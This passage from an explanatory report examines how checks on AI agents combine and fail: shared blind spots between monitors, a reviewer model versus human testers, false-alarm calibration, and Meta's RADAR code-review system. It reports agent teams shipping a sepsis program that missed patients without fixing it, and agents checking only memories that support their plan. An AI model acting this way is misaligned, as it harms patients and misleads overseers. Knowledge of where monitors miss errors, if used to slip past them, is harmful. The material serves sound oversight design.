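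On 100 questions that required information from several articles, one agent's success rate fell from 64% to about 38%. A second fell from 57% to 55% with the better form of intervention, and a third stayed at 70%. Nearly all the harm came from interventions in the first two steps, when the agent would otherwise have succeeded at once. In a test with one of the agents, interrupting equally often but at random did about as much harm as using the predictor, so the interruptions themselves seem to have caused most of the harm.

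A simple formula explains when intervention pays off. Let p now be the share of runs that fail without intervention, r the share of those that it rescues, and d the share of otherwise successful runs that it ruins. The success rate changes by

p × r − (1 − p) × d

which is positive only if p is greater than d/(r + d). If a warning rescues 20% of failing runs and ruins 5% of good ones, it helps only agents that fail more than 20% of the time. A more accurate predictor can reduce d by interrupting fewer good runs, but it can't make an agent better at using a warning.

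The formula correctly predicted a gain for an agent that failed about 89% of the time on a set of simulated household tasks. In a trial of 50 tasks, intervention rescued 12% of the failing runs and ruined 56% of the successful ones, so by the formula it should help only if the agent fails more than 82% of the time. On the full set of 202 tasks, the agent's success rate rose from 5.8% to 8.6% with intervention.

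Vasudev and colleagues also estimated what a perfect predictor could achieve by counting only interventions in runs that would otherwise have failed. On the questions about several articles, success would have risen by 4 to 8 points, depending on the agent. Running each task twice and always choosing the better result would have added 7 to 11 points, though this requires a second run and a perfect verifier at the end.

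These results are stronger evidence against vague warnings than against step checks in general. The standard warning did not identify the error, and undoing the last action doesn't help if the error happened much earlier. When the agent's own model wrote a more detailed explanation of the problem, one agent did somewhat better than with the standard warning, though still worse than with no intervention, and another fell from 37% to 25%. But these explanations contained no new evidence, whereas VeriMAP's checks can return the result of a calculation.

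Vasudev and colleagues recommend running 50 to 100 tasks with and without the intervention before adopting it, and repeating the trial for each new kind of task. A company with thousands of similar runs can do this easily, but the owner has only one report to check. She is better off with a few narrow checks that produce a warning only when they find something specific to correct. A general warning that the run "will probably fail" could lead her agent to change prices that were right. A check on units would instead flag Birch's row and quote the words "per bundle of twelve".

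## What several checks achieve together

A check on units, a gate on payments and a final reviewer would each miss some of the errors in the owner's task. The number of errors that get past all three depends on whether they miss the same ones, and on what happens when one check rejects work that another accepts.

### How misses combine

If two checks each miss 20% of errors, 4% of errors get past both when their misses are independent (0.2 × 0.2), and 20% do when they always miss the same ones.

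Most pairs fall in between. Suppose half of each check's misses have a common cause, such as a document that neither check can open. Then 10% of all errors get past both checks for that reason. Each check's other misses fall by chance among the remaining 90% of errors, so it misses about 11% of those, and both checks miss about 1%. The joint miss rate is therefore about 11%, nearly three times what it would be if the checks were independent.

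Almost all of that 11% comes from the common cause. A third check with the same weakness would lower the rate only to about 10%, and more checks of the same kind could not bring it below that. Giving the original two checks the missing document could lower the rate to about 1%.

Common causes of misses matter most when the checks are good. Two independent checks that each miss 2% of errors would together let through one error in 2,500. If half of each check's misses have a common cause, they would let through one in 100. The overlap matters less when the checks are weak. In Song's study, for example, Claude and GPT-5.4 shared about a fifth more misses than they would have if their misses were independent, but most of their shared misses can be explained by each model's own miss rate.

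A team has to measure the joint miss rate by running both checks on the same known errors and counting the ones that get past both, because it can't calculate that rate from the two separate miss rates. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends slipping known errors into the work that people approve, to see how many they catch under a normal load. A team could send the same errors through its automated checks and compare the results.

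### When the checks disagree

A team that uses two checks can block work if either check rejects it, or only if both do. The table shows the effect of each rule when each check misses 20% of errors and rejects 5% of correct work. The false alarm figures assume that the checks' false alarms are independent.

| Rule | Misses if independent | Misses if half have a common cause | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
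| One check alone | 20% | 20% | 5% |
| Block if either objects | 4% | 11% | 9.8% |
| Block only if both object | 36% | 29% | 0.3% |

Blocking work when either of two checks objects reduces misses but adds false alarms, while blocking only when both object does the reverse. By the acceptance formula, one check's approval multiplies the odds that the work is correct by 4.75. Approval from two independent checks multiplies them by about 23, or by about 8 if half of the misses have a common cause. If the team blocks only when both checks object, acceptance multiplies the odds by only about 3, because one mistaken approval is enough to let an error through.

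The better rule depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake. A false alarm about Alder's account number means a phone call for the owner, while a miss may cost her €4,800, so one objection should be enough to hold the payment. Claude Code's two-stage reviewer uses the opposite rule to limit interruptions. A majority vote among three independent checks would reduce both errors, to about 10% misses and 0.7% false alarms, but it requires a third check and would help much less if the misses have a common cause.

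### A person and a classifier on the same commands

Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers provides real counts for the same calculation, because auto mode's reviewer model judged the same dangerous commands as the testers. The model blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, and the testers stopped six that the model had allowed. The other counts can be calculated from the totals.

| | Testers stopped it | Testers approved it | Total |
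|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer model blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Reviewer model allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Blocking a command when either the model or the person objected would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%). The model alone stopped 89.0%, so the person added about half a percentage point. Requiring both to object would have stopped only 137 commands (13%).

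The testers also did worse on the commands that the model allowed, where a second check was needed. They stopped only 5% of these, compared with 15% of the commands that the model blocked. If the testers' misses had been independent of the model's, they would have stopped about 16 of the 116 commands that the model allowed, instead of six. Perhaps those commands looked more harmless to both the model and the testers.

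How much protection a check adds depends on the checks already in place. Adding the model to manual approval would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 14% to 90%. A team that already used the model would have gained very little protection, and many interruptions, by also asking people to approve every command. A person might add much more if they had few prompts to answer and had evidence that the model lacked.

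### False alarms over a whole run

False alarms add up across different checks, just as they do across repeated uses of one detector or gate. With 30 independent checks, each with a 2% false alarm rate, 45% of good runs would trigger at least one false alarm (1 − 0.98³⁰).

The team could reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence before each check objects. To disturb only 5% of good runs, each of the 30 checks could have a false alarm rate of just 0.17%, and at that setting it would miss many more errors. The team would also have to know in advance how many checks a run will pass through, which varies with the number of steps the agent takes.

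E-valuator, the method by Sadhuka and colleagues for setting a verifier's threshold, avoids this by fixing one false alarm limit for the entire run. It works with any verifier that scores the run after each step. The team first collects a few hundred runs whose outcomes it knows and divides them into two groups. From one group, a simple statistical model learns to calculate this ratio after every step:

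M = (probability of the scores so far in a failing run) / (probability of the same scores in a successful run)

Suppose 70% of an agent's runs succeed, but only 40% succeed when their first four scores look like the current run's. Then M is (0.6/0.4) × (0.7/0.3), or 3.5, so these scores are 3.5 times as likely in a failing run as in a successful one. M depends on the whole sequence of scores, so a slow decline can count as evidence of failure even if no single score is alarming.

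The team uses the other group of runs to set the threshold. For each successful run in that group, it records the peak, the highest value that M reached at any step. It then chooses a threshold that, with high confidence, no more than 5% of successful runs would ever cross. Because each peak covers a complete run, the number of times the verifier checks doesn't matter. With only 59 successful runs, the threshold for a 5% limit at 95% confidence is the highest peak among them. A larger sample usually allows a lower threshold, which catches more failures.

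The team needs the second group because it has only an estimate of the ratio. With an exact ratio, a threshold of 20 would guarantee a 5% limit on false alarms without that group. M would then behave like the money of a gambler who starts with €1 and bets at fair odds that the run will fail. If the run is in fact going to succeed, the expected value of the money stays at €1, so the chance that it ever reaches €20 is at most 5%. Sadhuka and colleagues tested a version that relied on this guarantee, and it exceeded its false alarm limit on four of six datasets, while E-valuator stayed within its limit on all six.

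On HotpotQA, a set of questions that take several lookups to answer, E-valuator was tested with a 40% limit on the share of successful runs flagged by mistake. It flagged 78% of the failing runs and 31% of the successful ones. Using the verifier's raw scores flagged 84% of the failing runs and 60% of the successful ones, while a single threshold on those scores, calibrated in the same way as E-valuator's, flagged 36% and 12%. A 40% limit is far too loose for most uses, and the verifiers in these tests were weak. On a set of maths problems, stopping runs early saved 16% of the agent's tokens but lowered the share of correct answers from 57% to 49%.

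E-valuator's more elaborate statistics may not always be necessary. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compared E-valuator with a single calibrated threshold on maths problems and harmful conversations. The threshold caught about as many failures and raised the alarm earlier, about halfway through the solution on the maths problems. This paper and the E-valuator paper used different verifiers, which may explain why their results differ. Both limit false alarms by calibrating on complete runs.

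Neither method can make up for a poor verifier. With false alarms limited to about 30%, monitors caught over 90% of one model's wrong solutions when they used a dedicated verifier, and about half when they used the model's own confidence in its words.

### More checkers can mean less checking

A person or an agent who knows that others are also checking may look less carefully, so adding a check can raise the miss rate of the others. The discussion so far has assumed that it doesn't. If each of two checkers misses 20% of errors when working alone but 50% when the other is also checking, together they miss 25% even if their misses are independent, which is more than either would miss alone.

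Social psychologists call this *diffusion of responsibility*. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) looked for it in teams of agents. In one task, agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up. The researchers compared a single agent with a team of nine running on the same model, made up of a manager and eight programmers who each wrote one part.

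The teams' programs caught fewer sepsis cases, by 59 percentage points with Claude Mythos Preview, about 35 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and five or less with two other models. Teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it missed patients, and to fix the problem once they noticed it. Each programmer had done its own part, but nobody was assigned to check whether the whole program was safe.

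These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the difference between teams and single agents. In a second task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, they accounted for only 16%, which may be due to chance. The researchers observed the behaviours rather than assigning them, so diffusion of responsibility is a good but unproven explanation for the sepsis result.

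Adding reviewers did not reliably help. The researchers tried a separate reviewer for each programmer, programmers reviewing each other, and review by the manager. They also told the reviewers to consider the whole system's safety and, in another version, told every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety. A group chat helped with some models but not others.

The best remedy combined a safety lead with a document of safety requirements. The lead was a programmer assigned to test the whole program and allowed to change any file, and the manager published the document before the work began. Across the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 32 percentage points higher with this combination than with the ordinary team. The lead alone raised it by 26 points and the document alone by 15. On the news task, the lead alone made almost no difference, while the combination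 closed about two thirds of the gap.

All the models were Claude models. A program that missed more patients also cost less, so the teams made a different compromise rather than a plain mistake. Still, the experiment gives a reason to be suspicious of a long list of approvals. If ten reviewers each approve one part, no one may have checked whether the parts work together. This concern doesn't apply to a program that compares two account numbers, because it does the same comparison however many other checks there are.

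### Where to put the checks

Few teams have the budget to check everything, and the evidence suggests they don't need to. *SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to score a coding agent's next action. If the score was low, the agent proposed alternatives and the small model picked the best. On SWE-bench Verified, choosing among alternatives this way on 3.4% of steps raised the share of bugs fixed from 75.5% to 77.2%, at 1.09 times the original cost. When the agent compared alternatives at every step and chose among them itself, it fixed 75.3% at 3.35 times the original cost.

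In a preliminary test, an agent scored 76.6% when it compared alternatives only in the closing phase of its work, about 4% of steps, and 75.0% when it did so at every fifth step. Each figure comes from one benchmark run, and the difference is about as large as the usual variation between runs, so the cost savings are much more certain than the accuracy gains.

An early check has to be worth more than waiting for the final one. In rough terms, it is worth adding if

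e × c × (L_end − L_now) > k + (1 − e) × a × f

Here e is the chance of an error at that point, and c is the share of such errors the check catches. L_end is the loss if the error is discovered at the end, and L_now is the loss if it is discovered immediately. Running the check adds a loss of k, its false alarm rate is a, and each false alarm adds a loss of f.

Suppose the account number on Alder's invoice has a 1% chance of being false, and a phone call that costs the owner €5 of her time would catch 90% of such frauds. If the money would be unrecoverable by the end, the call saves an average of 0.01 × 0.9 × €4,800, or about €43. But a wrong recommendation costs about the same to correct at the end as halfway through, so a separate early check on it has almost no value.

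The formula brings together four things to consider when placing a check:

- **Reversibility.** If nobody can undo an action, L_end includes the entire damage, so the check has to come first.
- **Visibility at the end.** An error that leaves no sign in the final output will probably get past the last reviewer, and its full cost then counts too.
- **Untrusted text.** An outsider who can write to the agent can make an error much more likely, and may also mislead a reviewer model. A fixed rule is safer there than another opinion.
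- **The cost of redoing work.** A wrong figure on step 3 of 200 can spoil everything after it, while a wrong word in the summary takes seconds to change.

Singapore's digital economy agency, IMDA, advises organisations to require human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions and to audit that oversight regularly. Reid and colleagues recommend leaving low-risk, reversible actions to automated rules. They also recommend capping each reviewer's workload and having the system slow or pause agents when the queue exceeds that cap.

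Checking each irreversible action separately may not be enough. In *The Irreversibility Budget* (2026), separate checks approved every action, yet the total risk from a group of agents exceeded the permitted amount by up to 48 times. A shared account that counted each irreversible effect against the limit, and refused further actions once the limit was reached, kept the total within it whenever each effect was assigned the right amount. How to set those amounts is still an open problem. It is simple for money, where a limit of €3,000 per order doesn't stop an agent from placing ten orders, but a monthly limit caps the total.

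When checks are limited, the agent should not choose what to check. According to *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026), agents concentrate on memories that support their existing plan. They check a memory containing a constraint that matters to the decision far less often than the same memory with the constraint removed. An agent might therefore recheck Cedar's price twice but never check whether last spring's permission to spend €5,000 still applies.

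### Sorting code changes by risk at Meta

Meta has used these ideas on a large scale. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of code changes per developer rose by 51% in a year, mostly because of AI agents, while the share that people reviewed within a day fell. Meta responded with RADAR, which approves low-risk changes automatically and sends the rest to people.

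RADAR checks most changes written by AI tools in three layers. Fixed rules exclude sensitive code, such as code that affects financial reporting. A statistical model then estimates how likely the change is to cause an incident, and only changes below a set level of risk continue. Finally, a reviewer model reads the code, and the change passes only if the model finds no sign of risk and rates its confidence at 8 out of 10 or higher. A change that fails any layer goes to a person, so a false alarm leads only to an ordinary human review.

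The system also limits the damage when its checks miss a bad change. One of Meta's main tools for automated changes follows standard instructions for each type of task. A set of instructions can qualify for automatic approval only after 60 days without an incident, and Meta caps the number of changes made with it per day. Approved changes from AI tools wait for a set period in which a person can still reject them.

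RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and put 331,720 of them into use. The changes it reviewed were reverted a third as often as other changes and caused production incidents a fiftieth as often. Their median time in review was 35% lower than with human reviewers.

RADAR was designed to handle the safest changes, so these numbers do not show that it reviews code better than people do. In an example from Meta, its risk model flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. A flagged change would then be 13.5 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one, before any review. Much of RADAR's good record may therefore come from receiving safer changes. The rates also cover all the changes RADAR reviewed, including about 200,000 that it did not put into use itself.

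Adams and colleagues acknowledge that Meta didn't assign changes to RADAR at random. They report that relaxing the risk threshold from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50% did not make safety worse, but they don't give separate rates for before and after. The case is good evidence that a company can take much routine work away from human reviewers without an obvious rise in incidents. It is much weaker evidence about the risky changes, because the paper doesn't measure whether people use the time they save to review those more carefully.

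### A plan for the supplier task

The owner has far fewer cases than Meta and can't estimate most of these rates. But she can sort the parts of her task by how serious an error in each would be.

| Part of the task | Could she undo an error? | Would it show in the report? | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the price lists | Yes, but the later work depends on it | No | Before the agent builds the table, a program confirms that it opened each supplier's newest list |
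| Entering the prices | Yes, with some rework | Perhaps | A step check confirms that every price is for a single box |
| Paying Alder | Perhaps not | No | The payment tool accepts only the account on file, and the owner phones Alder about any other |
| Sending messages | No | No | A fixed rule stops the agent from sending one supplier's documents to another |
| Ordering boxes | Only if the supplier agrees | In part | The software enforces a monthly spending limit, and the agent must compare current prices before it orders |
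| Recommending a supplier | Yes, until she signs | Yes, with the table attached | A different model reviews the report once, with access to the folder and old invoices |

Most of these checks are simple programs or fixed rules, because the dangerous parts of the task happen to have exact answers. Suppose five of them each disturb 0.5% of good runs and the final reviewer wrongly objects to 5%. If these false alarms are independent, about 7% of good runs would be disturbed. In roughly two thirds of those, the reviewer would be objecting to the report, which the owner can resolve by reading the table.

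She should ask the final reviewer whether she can rely on the recommendation, as well as whether each section looks right. The reviewer may notice the misread discount by checking the old invoices.

All six checks still depend on the owner's idea of the task, so they can all fail together if that idea is flawed. If Cedar charges €400 for delivery and she never thought to ask about delivery costs, the agent can use the newest lists, convert every price correctly, pass every check and still recommend the wrong supplier.
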